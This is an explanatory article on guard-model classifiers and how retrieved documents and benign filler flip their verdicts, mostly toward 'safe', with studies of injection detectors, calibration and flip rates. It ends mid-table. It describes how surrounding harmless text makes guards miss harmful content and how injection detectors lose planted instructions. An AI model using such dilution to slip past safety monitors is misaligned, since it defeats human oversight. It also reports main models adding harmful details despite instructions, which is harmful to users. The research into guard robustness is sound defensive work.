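# Guard models under attack: verdict flips in retrieval-augmented generation and miscalibrated safety scores

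## What a guard model is and how it reaches a verdict

A guard model is a classifier that labels a large language model's input, output, or both as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the main model, which answers the user. Developers train main models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the training, so many products add a guard as a second layer. Operators can update or replace the guard without retraining anything else. However, most guards are also language models, so their verdicts can change with the text surrounding the content they are judging.

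Guard models grew out of tools for moderating social media posts. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that those tools suited chatbots badly because they did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, and each enforced one fixed policy. The team, at Meta, instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to do the classifying, and most later guards follow that pattern.

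### One request through the system

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers from its own library of leaflets, and a customer asks which painkillers are dangerous to take together. An input guard first judges the customer's prompt. If the verdict is safe, the system searches the library and adds the leaflets that best match the question to the prompt. The main model then uses these leaflets to write a response, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An output guard judges the response, usually together with the prompt, and the customer sees either the response or a refusal.

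Many products filter only inputs or only outputs. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for its current guard, input filtering stops unsafe content before the main model processes it. Output filtering lets the main model respond well to a bad prompt, so the system censors only answers that are themselves unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but also increased refusals more.

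A designer also has to decide whether the guard receives the retrieved documents. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, put the choice in symbols. Let x be the query, R_k(x) the k documents that the retriever returns for it, and T the template that joins them:

x_RAG = T(x, R_k(x))

An input guard g_in can judge x or x_RAG. An output guard g_out can judge the pair (x, y) or the pair (x_RAG, y), where y is the response. In the pharmacy example, x is the customer's one-line question, and x_RAG is that question plus several pages of leaflets about drug interactions. The question is the same in both, so the verdict should be the same if the leaflets are harmless.

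Attacks can also come through documents. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document or tool output to redirect the model that reads it. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, written to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The two can look very different to a classifier. The injections tested in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) included instructions that only changed the language or encoding of the output. These instructions contain no harmful content, so a guard that looks for dangerous subject matter has little to detect.

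### Three designs

The smallest guards are encoder classifiers. An encoder reads the whole input at once, and a final layer turns the result into one number per class, without generating text. ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are both encoder classifiers designed to detect attacks on the model rather than harmful topics in general. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, it accepts up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and developers should split longer inputs into segments and scan each one. A few retrieved documents can exceed this limit.

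The second design is the fine-tuned generative guard, an ordinary language model trained to write a verdict. The guard built by Inan and colleagues takes four inputs: a list of forbidden categories, a statement of whether to judge the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories violated. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, added the refusal label because a harmfulness label can't distinguish a needless refusal from a helpful answer to an innocent question, as both are harmless. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text breaks one stated policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content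 whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply.

The third design gives a general model a written policy. She and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, using the same classification prompt as for Llama Guard. OpenAI later released versions fine-tuned for the job. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and infers it from thousands of labelled examples, whereas these models receive the policy at the moment of use and reason about it before answering. Developers can therefore change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's own launches.

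It isn't settled whether written-out reasoning helps a guard. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards from the same base model with and without it and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na's label-only encoder also matched a reasoning guard built on a much larger model, though Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

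| Guard | Built from | Judges | Native output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | DeBERTa-v3-base encoder | prompts and documents, for injection | safe / injection |
| Prompt Guard 2 | BERT-type encoder, 86M or 22M | prompts and documents, for injection and jailbreaks | benign / malicious |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1, 8B | prompts and responses | safe / unsafe, plus categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned to 12B | prompts and responses, text and images | safe / unsafe, plus categories |
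| WildGuard | Mistral, 7B | prompts and responses | harm in each, plus refusal |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2; 2B, 9B or 27B | prompts and responses | yes / no for each policy |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3; 0.6B, 4B or 8B | prompts and responses | safe / controversial / unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss, 20B or 120B | whatever the policy covers | label set by the policy, after reasoning |

Several of these guards are old for the field but have no direct replacement. In August 2026 Meta's developer site listed no guard newer than Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, both from 2025. *PGuard* (2026), which introduced a new guard in November 2026, still used Llama Guard 4 as a baseline. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image moderation model, so the 2024 ShieldGemma models remain the text version. Newer guards include Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, a reasoning guard that *TRACE* (2026) describes. NVIDIA's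 Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 are also newer, and both appear in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA. Research lags behind these releases by varying amounts. Biswas tested Prompt Guard 2, and She and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, so their results concern guards that Meta still offers. The broadest study of confidence scores, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), covers nothing newer than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

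### From logits to a verdict

A generative guard appears to give a one-word answer, but there is a number underneath. Before writing each token, a language model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two verdict words at the point where the verdict comes, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale the two so that they sum to one:

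p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

A guard's score is the probability of harm it assigns to an input. An operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks any input that scores at or above it.

Suppose a guard reads a harmful prompt and produces logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the prompt. If adding retrieved documents moves the logits to 1.2 and 1.6, the score falls to 0.40 and the system allows the same prompt. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would have blocked both versions, so whether a shift in the score changes the verdict depends partly on the operator's choice of threshold.

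The guard's score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1.5 gives 0.82, 5 gives 0.993 and 7 gives 0.999, so a guard whose logits are usually far apart will give near-certain scores almost all the time, whether or not its accuracy justifies them.

Guards differ in the details. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* documentation describes using the probability of the first token directly, which should come to nearly the same thing in a guard that almost always opens with one of two words. The ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma* (2024) adds two adjustable constants:

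score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of the token. Raising the temperature T above 1, or α above 0, pulls scores towards 0.5. At T = 2 and α = 0, the score of 0.82 above becomes 0.68. The team's benchmark runs used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the plain formula. ShieldGemma scores each type of harm separately and takes the highest score as the overall score.

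Encoder classifiers do the same arithmetic on the outputs of their final layer. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 shows a greeting scoring 0.001 and a textbook injection scoring 1.000. Guards that reason first are harder to score this way, because they write an argument before giving the label, and the label's probability depends on that argument. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the written rationale as the basis for trusting a decision, whereas other classifiers offer a confidence score.

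Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that the problem is the single verdict token. Training a guard to get one word right rewards it for finding any cue that separates safe from unsafe text, without requiring it to account for the rest of the text. In one of their examples, moving a phrase about credit card details to another place in the prompt reversed the verdict. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

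### Misses, false alarms and ranking

A guard model's miss rate is the share of harmful content that it labels safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content that it labels unsafe. On Meta's own English test of model responses, Llama Guard 4 had a miss rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 11%.

The 11% false positive rate produces many false alarms because most traffic is harmless. If 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful and Meta's rates hold, the guard catches 345 of them and misses 155. It also blocks 1,045 of the 9,500 harmless responses, so about three out of four blocked responses are harmless. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful responses through.

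Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare guards without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could change many verdicts at a fixed threshold.

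Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8B model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The same model did better in whichever mode was closer to the data labellers' view of what is unsafe.

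Distribution shift, a separate problem, occurs when the inputs a guard receives in use differ from those on which developers trained or tuned it. Inan and colleagues built their original training set from opening prompts and single replies, which look nothing like a question with pages of reference text attached. Jailbreaks also shift the distribution. Rao and colleagues found that the open guards of 2024 did fairly well on direct harmful requests but did poorly when the same sort of request came as a jailbreak, so they added thousands of jailbreaks, both harmful and harmless, to WildGuard's training data.

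### Wrong, unstable or badly calibrated

The obvious failure is a wrong verdict, but a verdict can also be unstable, changing when only the surrounding text changes. The flip rate, as She and colleagues call it, is the share of cases in which this happens. A guard's confidence in its verdicts can also fail to match its accuracy. A score of 0.02, for example, amounts to 98% confidence that the input is safe. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the guard is right, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of the gap.

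A guard model can be miscalibrated even when its verdicts are all correct. Suppose a guard labels 100 prompts correctly, with or without retrieved documents, and gives every harmful prompt a score of 0.55 and every harmless one 0.45. Its verdicts never flip and its AUROC is 1, but its scores imply only 55% confidence in verdicts that are always right. An operator who sent every verdict below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would send all 100.

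Instability is harder to isolate, and it may not show up in the other measures. Suppose a guard misses 10 of 100 harmful prompts, then misses a different 10 when the same 100 prompts are surrounded by harmless documents. Its miss rate is 10% both times, and if it reports 90% confidence in every verdict, it is also perfectly calibrated both times. A benchmark that reported only accuracy and calibration would show no change, even though 20 of the 100 verdicts flipped. The documents do not change whether a prompt is harmful, so one of the two verdicts in every flip must be wrong. But a flip rate of zero does not rule out errors, since a guard that labels everything safe never flips and misses every attack.

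## How often retrieved documents change the verdict

Retrieval can make a main model less safe even when nobody has tampered with the documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models with no guard in front of them, first without retrieval and then with five passages from English Wikipedia in the prompt. Eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B answered 0.3% of the questions unsafely without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of 16 risk categories without retrieval and all 16 with it.

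Harmful passages explain only a small part of that rise. The researchers had two language models check the retrieved passages and counted a passage as unsafe only if both agreed. By that test, 5.3% of the sets of five contained an unsafe passage. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the others. Weighting each rate by how often it applied gives back the overall figure:

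0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% = 1.7% + 7.5% = 9.2%

About four in five of the unsafe answers followed documents that had passed the check. In some, the model put harmless material to harmful use, for example by rewriting an article on countering climate change denial as a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly involves questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

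Later studies mostly agree. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that models refused fewer harmful requests once they could search Wikipedia or the web. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even web pages warning against a harmful act made models more compliant, by 25% on average. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly. All five of its models gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic without containing the answer, however, three models returned to roughly their rate without retrieval, or below it, while Phi-4 stayed slightly above its usual rate and Qwen-2.5-7B well above it. Random documents produced the safest behaviour. Harmless documents therefore seem to make only some models less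 safe, and An and colleagues' checkers may have passed some documents that did contain answers.

Both teams relied on guards to decide which answers were unsafe. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2. Indira Saravanan and Fraser took a majority vote of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They measured agreement between the three with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, and each scored just under 0.5 with ShieldGemma. If retrieved documents also change guards' verdicts, the results of studies like these are less reliable. The problem is bigger for a product with retrieval, because its output guard is supposed to catch the extra unsafe answers.

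### What counts as a flip

She and colleagues tested guards for this weakness in a study they posted in October 2025 as *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* and later retitled. They began with a robustness requirement. An input guard meets it if every query x gets the same verdict on its own and inside the retrieval prompt x_RAG:

g_in(x) = g_in(x_RAG)

An output guard meets it if every response y gets the same verdict next to either version of the query:

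g_out(x, y) = g_out(x_RAG, y)

The second equation has the same response on both sides, so any change in the verdict must come from the text that accompanies the response.

The flip rate is the share of cases that break the requirement:

input flip rate = (queries where g_in(x) ≠ g_in(x_RAG)) / (all queries)

output flip rate = (pairs where g_out(x, y) ≠ g_out(x_RAG, y)) / (all query–response pairs)

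Calculating these rates requires no labels, so an operator could measure them on real traffic. But a flip rate doesn't show which of the two verdicts was right, so She and colleagues distinguish negative flips, which change a correct verdict to a wrong one, from positive flips, which do the reverse.

When every query is harmful, a negative flip by an input guard is a new miss and a positive flip is a new catch. The two partly cancel, which gives a simple relation:

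change in miss rate = flip rate × (negative share − positive share)

The requirement is easier to defend for queries than for responses. A request for working malware is harmful whatever encyclopedia text comes with it. But whether a response breaks a policy can depend on the setting. For example, An and colleagues suggest that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes might not count as practising law without authorisation. She and colleagues restrict their claim to general-purpose guards, whose verdicts should depend on the query or response, not the documents. That seems right for most of their policy, but a few flips by output guards could be defensible readings of the rules.

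### The test

The five guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, which ran at low reasoning effort. All five ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. The same input should therefore get the same verdict each time, so random sampling is unlikely to have caused the flips.

The team collected harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and had 6,795 after removing duplicates. It treated all of them as harmful because the benchmarks' creators had written them to be. Two of the benchmarks, AART and HarmfulQA, supplied about three quarters of the queries, so the averages mostly reflect behaviour on those two.

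For each query, a retriever picked the top five passages from a May 2025 copy of English Wikipedia, split into about 27.9 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each. It used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeating a word adds less each time, and longer passages score somewhat lower for the same matches. BM25 does not represent meaning, so in the pharmacy example, a question about "painkillers" would match leaflets that use that word but could miss one that only mentions "analgesics".

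To test output guards, the team also had eight language models answer the 6,795 retrieval prompts. This produced 54,179 responses instead of the full 54,360 because some prompts were too long for some models. Each guard judged every response twice, once with the plain query and once with the query and its documents.

### Input guards: mostly new misses

Adding retrieved documents changed input guards' verdicts on an average of 10.9% of harmful queries, with a range of 3% to 24% across guards. On average, 72% of a guard's flips were negative, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

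Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, at 24%, and about 90% of its flips were negative. On 1,000 harmful queries, 240 verdicts would change. The guard would let through about 216 queries that it would otherwise have blocked, and block about 24 that it would otherwise have missed. That is about 192 more misses, a rise of 19.2 percentage points in the miss rate. If an operator tested Llama Guard 4 on bare queries and then passed it whole retrieval prompts, it would miss many more harmful queries than it did in the test.

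The relation above holds for each guard, but it need not hold for averages across guards. Applied to the average flip rate of 10.9% and the average negative share of 72%, it gives 10.9 × (0.72 − 0.28), or 4.8 points, while the reported average is 7.3. Suppose one guard flips on 2% of queries, half in each direction, so its miss rate stays the same. Another flips on 20%, with 90% of the flips negative, so its miss rate rises by 16 points. The mean rise is 8 points, but applying the relation to the mean flip rate of 11% and the mean negative share of 70% gives only 4.4.

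The same thing happens with the five real guards. Those that flipped more also tended to have a larger negative share, which an average that weights every guard equally doesn't show. Llama Guard 4 alone accounts for 3.8 of the 7.3 points (19.2 divided by five). Working backwards from 7.3 and 10.9, about 83% of all flips, pooled across guards, must have been negative, compared with 72% when each guard counts equally.

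Harmful Wikipedia passages probably don't explain the new misses. An and colleagues found few such passages with nearly the same setup, and a passage about malware should push a guard towards "unsafe", but most flips went the other way. On harmless queries, most flips corrected a false alarm. The new misses and the corrected false alarms both fit a general drift towards "safe".

On queries without retrieved documents, each version of Llama Guard missed more than the one before. Llama Guard 4 therefore started with the highest miss rate of the three, and its performance also fell the most when documents were added.

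### Output guards: a different ranking and a murkier picture

Output guards changed their verdicts on 5% to 15% of responses, with a mean of 8.4%. This was slightly less often than input guards did, but different guards did well in each role.

As input guards, the two gpt-oss models flipped their verdicts least often, with the 120b version ahead of the 20b, followed by Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4. As output guards, the Llama Guards ranked in the reverse order, and gpt-oss-20b fell from second place to last, flipping on about 15% of responses. She et al. conclude that robustness depends on the task, but they don't identify why a guard can be stable in one role but not the other.

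It is also harder to tell whether these flips did harm. A harmful query can get a harmless response, such as a refusal, so the query's origin doesn't determine the correct label. She and colleagues examined 30 flips per guard by hand and judged 96 of the 150 (64%) negative. The counts below vary widely between guards. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each sample of 30.

| Output guard | Negative flips out of 30 | Share | 95% interval |
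|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 | 57% | 39–73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 33% | 19–51% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 73% | 56–86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23 | 77% | 59–88% |

For Llama Guard 3, the documents corrected twice as many of the sampled verdicts as they made wrong. Its interval just reaches 50%, so the true effect could be neutral, but the sample contains no evidence that documents made this guard less accurate on responses to harmful queries. Even with so few labels, it is clear that documents made Llama Guard 4 and the gpt-oss models less accurate. They could have made Llama Guard 2 either more or less accurate.

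The team labelled fewer than one in a hundred flips. A mean flip rate of 8.4% on 54,179 responses comes to roughly 4,550 flips per guard, or about 22,800 across the five. The 64% also gives each guard the same weight, although gpt-oss-20b produced far more flips than the steadiest guards. The figure is a reasonable summary of the labelled sample but only a rough estimate for any larger set of flips.

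Some negative flips by output guards are new false alarms, not new misses. The team labelled another 50 flips on responses to harmless queries, bringing the total to 200. Of these, 93 (46.5%) went from safe to unsafe and 107 went from unsafe to safe, while 127 of the 200 were negative. Even if all 107 changes to "safe" were mistakes, at least 20 negative flips must have been changes to "unsafe", which are false alarms. The true number could be much higher. For an operator, these flips mean blocked answers and annoyed customers. The 8.4% therefore can't be converted into a rise in the miss rate, although the input results can.

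### What else changed along with the documents

All five guards used the same policy, a list of 16 categories that includes malware and fraud but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Sharing a policy makes the comparison fair in one sense, but these categories differ from the ones Meta trained the Llama Guards on. A guard may be less confident when it applies unfamiliar categories, and a verdict close to the threshold flips more easily. Llama Guard's flip rates could therefore be lower under its default policy, but the study did not test this.

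She et al. also measured flip rates at only one threshold. They used the label each guard wrote, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5 for a model choosing between two words at temperature 0. Operators who use a different threshold would see different flip rates.

A more serious gap is that She and colleagues did not test the template separately from the documents. The template opens with an instruction to answer the question using only the model's own knowledge and the documents provided. The passages follow under numbered labels, and the query comes last, labeled as a question. A guard that receives x_RAG therefore gets new instructions and a new layout as well as the Wikipedia text. They compared x_RAG only with the bare query, and the zero-document point in their charts is also the bare query, without the template.

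The study did not test the template with the query in it and no documents. Comparing the flip rate between that prompt and the bare query with the rate for five passages would show how much of the effect comes from the template's wording rather than the passages. The available evidence is indirect. Swapping the retrieved passages for random ones changed the flip rates of several guards, so the content of the documents matters at least somewhat. But most of the flips appeared with a single document and further ones added little, as would be expected if part of the effect came from the template, since the whole template is added with the first document.

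Better evidence on this point comes from an experiment without a retrieval template. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. They first screened the passages with a panel of guards and discarded any that at least one guard labelled unsafe. The five passages in She et al. total at least 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, so the closest comparison in *LongGuard* is between its shortest inputs, at about 250 words, and those of about 1,000 words.

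Over that range, the share of harmful texts that Llama Guard 4 caught fell from 55.5% to 25.1%. The mean across all 15 guard settings in the test fell from 73% to 61%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 83.7% to 81.6%. Harmless encyclopedia text can therefore make a guard miss harmful content even without a retrieval template, and Llama Guard 4 is especially prone to this. The wording of She and colleagues' template is thus unlikely to explain all of their result.

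*LongGuard* doesn't establish how much of the 10.9% flip rate the documents caused. Chen and colleagues reported the share of harmful texts caught at each length, not a flip rate, and their shortest inputs already contained some filler. They also mixed prompts with responses and put the harmful text at various positions, while She and colleagues always put the query last. These differences may also affect how the guards rank. Llama Guard 3 was the steadiest of the Llama Guards when She and colleagues used it on queries, but in *LongGuard* the share of harmful texts it caught fell from 66.1% to 37.7%, almost as large a drop as Llama Guard 4's.

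## Which parts of the added text cause flips, and what reduces them

A retrieval prompt adds documents to the query, and these can vary in number, topic and the retriever that chose them. An output guard also judges a response, and its verdict may depend on which model wrote that response. She et al. varied these factors one at a time. None of them explained most of the flips, though the flip rate understates the effect of the number of documents.

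### One document or ten

The team reran its test with one, three, five, eight and ten passages. One passage produced nearly the full effect. Among input guards, Llama Guard 4 flipped somewhat more often with each addition, Llama Guard 2 flipped slightly more often, and the other three barely changed. Llama Guard 2 was left out above five passages because most prompts no longer fitted in its context window. Among output guards, gpt-oss-20b's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the others' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

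She and colleagues conclude that context length itself is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. That seems right for the flip rate, but for two of the guards, the direction of the flips changed a lot as documents accumulated. The last column below is the negative share minus the positive share, which gives the net number of new misses per 100 flips.

| Input guard | Passages | Negative share | Positive share | Net new misses per 100 flips |
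|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 50.4% | 49.6% | about 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 75.1% | 24.9% | about 50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1 | 55.1% | 44.9% | about 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 10 | 94.7% | 5.3% | about 89 |

With one passage, Llama Guard 3's flips in the two directions almost cancelled out, so its miss rate hardly changed. With ten, it flipped about as often, but the net increase in misses equalled half the number of flips. A single document seems to disturb borderline verdicts in both directions, while further documents seem to push them towards "safe". For these two guards, the flip rate alone therefore does not show the added risk of retrieving ten passages instead of one.

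This also makes the result easier to reconcile with *LongGuard*, where guards caught less harmful text as the Wikipedia filler around it grew. To test whether length itself caused the drop, Chen and colleagues filled the input with copies of the harmful text instead. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of harmful inputs caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with copies. Length alone could therefore account for about a third of the drop (17.9 of 50.9 points), and dilution by harmless text for the rest. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes the same effect in Llama 3, a general model. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, the model found fewer of them as the number of harmless sentences grew.

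Chen and colleagues then examined the internal computations of six guards. A transformer gives earlier tokens different weights, called attention, when it computes its verdict. As the filler grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the attention on the harmful text shrank by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits narrowed. When the researchers hid the filler from the guards in inputs of 8,000 words or more, the share of harmful inputs caught rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. This is good evidence that the filler impaired detection, at least in inputs much longer than a typical retrieval prompt.

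Guards also caught harmful text in prompts more often when it was at either end than in the middle. The gap was 6.7 points in 250-word prompts and 30.9 points in 16,000-word prompts. The template in the retrieval experiment always put the query last, where guards are more likely to catch harmful text. A template with documents on both sides of the query might cause more misses.

### Topic, retriever and the model that answers

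To test whether relevance affects flips, She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with five drawn at random from the same Wikipedia collection. As input guards, Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models flipped less often with random passages, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. As output guards, every model except gpt-oss-120b flipped less often, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. The team suggests that relevant text distracts a guard from the response, whereas irrelevant text is easier to ignore.

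Chen and colleagues found the opposite. On average, their guards caught 1.7 to 4.5 points more harmful text, depending on length, when the filler was on the same topic. The only clear exception was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They call this effect priming, meaning that related text keeps the guard's representation of the risk active. In both studies, however, Llama Guard 4 did worse with random text and the gpt-oss family did worse with related text. The studies disagree about Llama Guard 3. The effect is small in either direction, so changing which documents the system retrieves is unlikely to fix the problem.

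Changing the retriever helped a little more. Contriever, a dense retriever, converts the query and every passage each into a list of 768 numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the query's. Unlike BM25, it can connect "painkillers" with a leaflet that only mentions "analgesics". With Contriever, every input guard and four of the five output guards flipped less often, but many flips remained. The negative share fell for the gpt-oss input guards and rose for Llama Guard 2, so a lower flip rate doesn't guarantee a smaller rise in misses.

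The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the response, in ways no one has explained. Responses from Google's Gemma-7B produced the lowest flip rates for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the highest for gpt-oss-20b. Responses written from random passages caused fewer flips than those written from relevant passages, perhaps because they were more obviously safe or unsafe. An operator who replaces the main model should measure the output guard's flip rate again, even if the guard and the documents stay the same.

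### Benign-context bias

The clearest hint about what the documents do comes from harmless queries. She et al. tested 1,569 from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K, two benchmarks of innocent prompts that models tend to refuse. With five passages added, input guards changed their verdicts on about 14% of these queries on average, somewhat more than on harmful ones. But only 33% of the flips were negative, meaning from correct to incorrect (10% to 57% across guards). At those average rates, a guard checking 1,000 harmless queries would change 140 verdicts, correcting about 94 false alarms and creating about 46 new ones.

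The team calls this drift towards "safe" a benign-context bias. Encyclopedia text removes false alarms on harmless queries, but it also makes guards miss harmful ones. The team offers two possible reasons but can't distinguish between them from their experiment. Guards may have learned to associate informational prose with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a complicated input leaves them uncertain.

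Noise could explain the result on harmful queries more easily than the result on harmless ones. If the documents flipped every verdict with the same probability, the share of flips that are negative (from right to wrong) would equal the guard's accuracy on bare queries. A guard that started out right on 72% of harmful queries would then show 72% negative flips, so the result on harmful queries is weak evidence of a bias. On harmless queries, noise would produce a 33% negative share only if the guard had started out wrong on two thirds of them. That is conceivable for the worst guards on benchmarks built to provoke false alarms, but less plausible across all five guards.

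*LongGuard* provides a better check, because noise should make a guard worse on both harmful and harmless text. As filler grew from 250 to 1,000 words, Llama Guard 4 caught less than half as much harmful text as before, but the share of harmless texts it labelled safe rose from 92.6% to 97.9%. That share also rose for Llama Guard 3, from 92.1% to 95.8%, so both guards were drifting towards "safe". Chen and colleagues did not find this bias in NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V3, which missed more harmful texts over the same range but also labelled fewer harmless ones safe, down from 86.3% to 74.0%.

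The documents probably reduce false alarms less in practice than in this test. OR-Bench-Hard-1K supplied 1,319 of the 1,569 queries, and ordinary questions cause fewer false alarms, which leaves fewer for the documents to correct. The guards that improve most on harmless queries also differ from those that get worse most on harmful ones. Llama Guard 4 flipped most on harmful queries and least on harmless ones.

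### Probes with blank and padded inputs

Liu and colleagues tested whether output guards base their scores on the response. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response can't be harmful, so a guard that scored only the response would give a probability of "safe" near 100% for both sets. Llama Guard 3 gave an average of 62.9% for the safe prompts and 16.4% for the unsafe ones. The original Llama Guard gave 62.1% and 29.0%, and Llama Guard 2 gave 63.0% and 21.5%. All three guards' scores therefore depended partly on the prompt. When the prompt was also blank, Llama Guard 3 gave 98.8%, so even the safe prompts lowered its score.

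This shows one way documents can influence an output guard. If the text accompanying the response changes the score, then adding five passages to a one-line query can change it too. But the probe contained no documents, and its blank response left the guard with only the prompt to judge. The prompt may matter less when the response is several paragraphs long. The probe also doesn't explain the direction of the flips. If documents affected output guards only by making the prompt look safer, most output flips would go towards "safe", but nearly half of those that She and colleagues labelled by hand went towards "unsafe".

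In a related probe, Liu and colleagues found that a single word can move a guard model's score. When the entire prompt was a space, the original Llama Guard put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%. When the prompt was only the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%. WildGuard's probability fell much less, from 99.5% to 92.0%.

Biswas tested the surrounding text more directly by running injection detectors on injected instructions with no harmful wording. ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average attack score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a host document. Since the host document also makes the input longer, Biswas next surrounded the same instructions with either coherent harmless text or meaningless padding of equal length. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with coherent text and 0.600 with padding. Because the inputs were the same length, the difference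 must come from the content of the surrounding text.

The padding may not be a neutral comparison, because adding it raised the score above the 0.523 that the instructions received alone. The drop from 0.523 to 0.007 is a fairer measure of the coherent text's effect, and is still nearly total.

Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero throughout, which isn't evidence that its scores are stable. The 86-million-parameter version gave them an average of 0.001 before Biswas added any text, so the score had almost no room to fall. The experiment therefore demonstrates suppression in one detector, for one kind of instruction. It makes benign-context bias more plausible in guards that look for harmful topics, but Biswas didn't test any of those guards.

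Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, found both patterns in a larger set of detectors. They planted instructions in legal contracts and had eleven injection guards score each instruction alone and inside a contract. For instructions in the usual style of a prompt injection, several guards recognised the text alone and then lost it in the document:

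| Guard | Instructions recognised alone | Contracts flagged when they contained one of those instructions |
|---|---|---|
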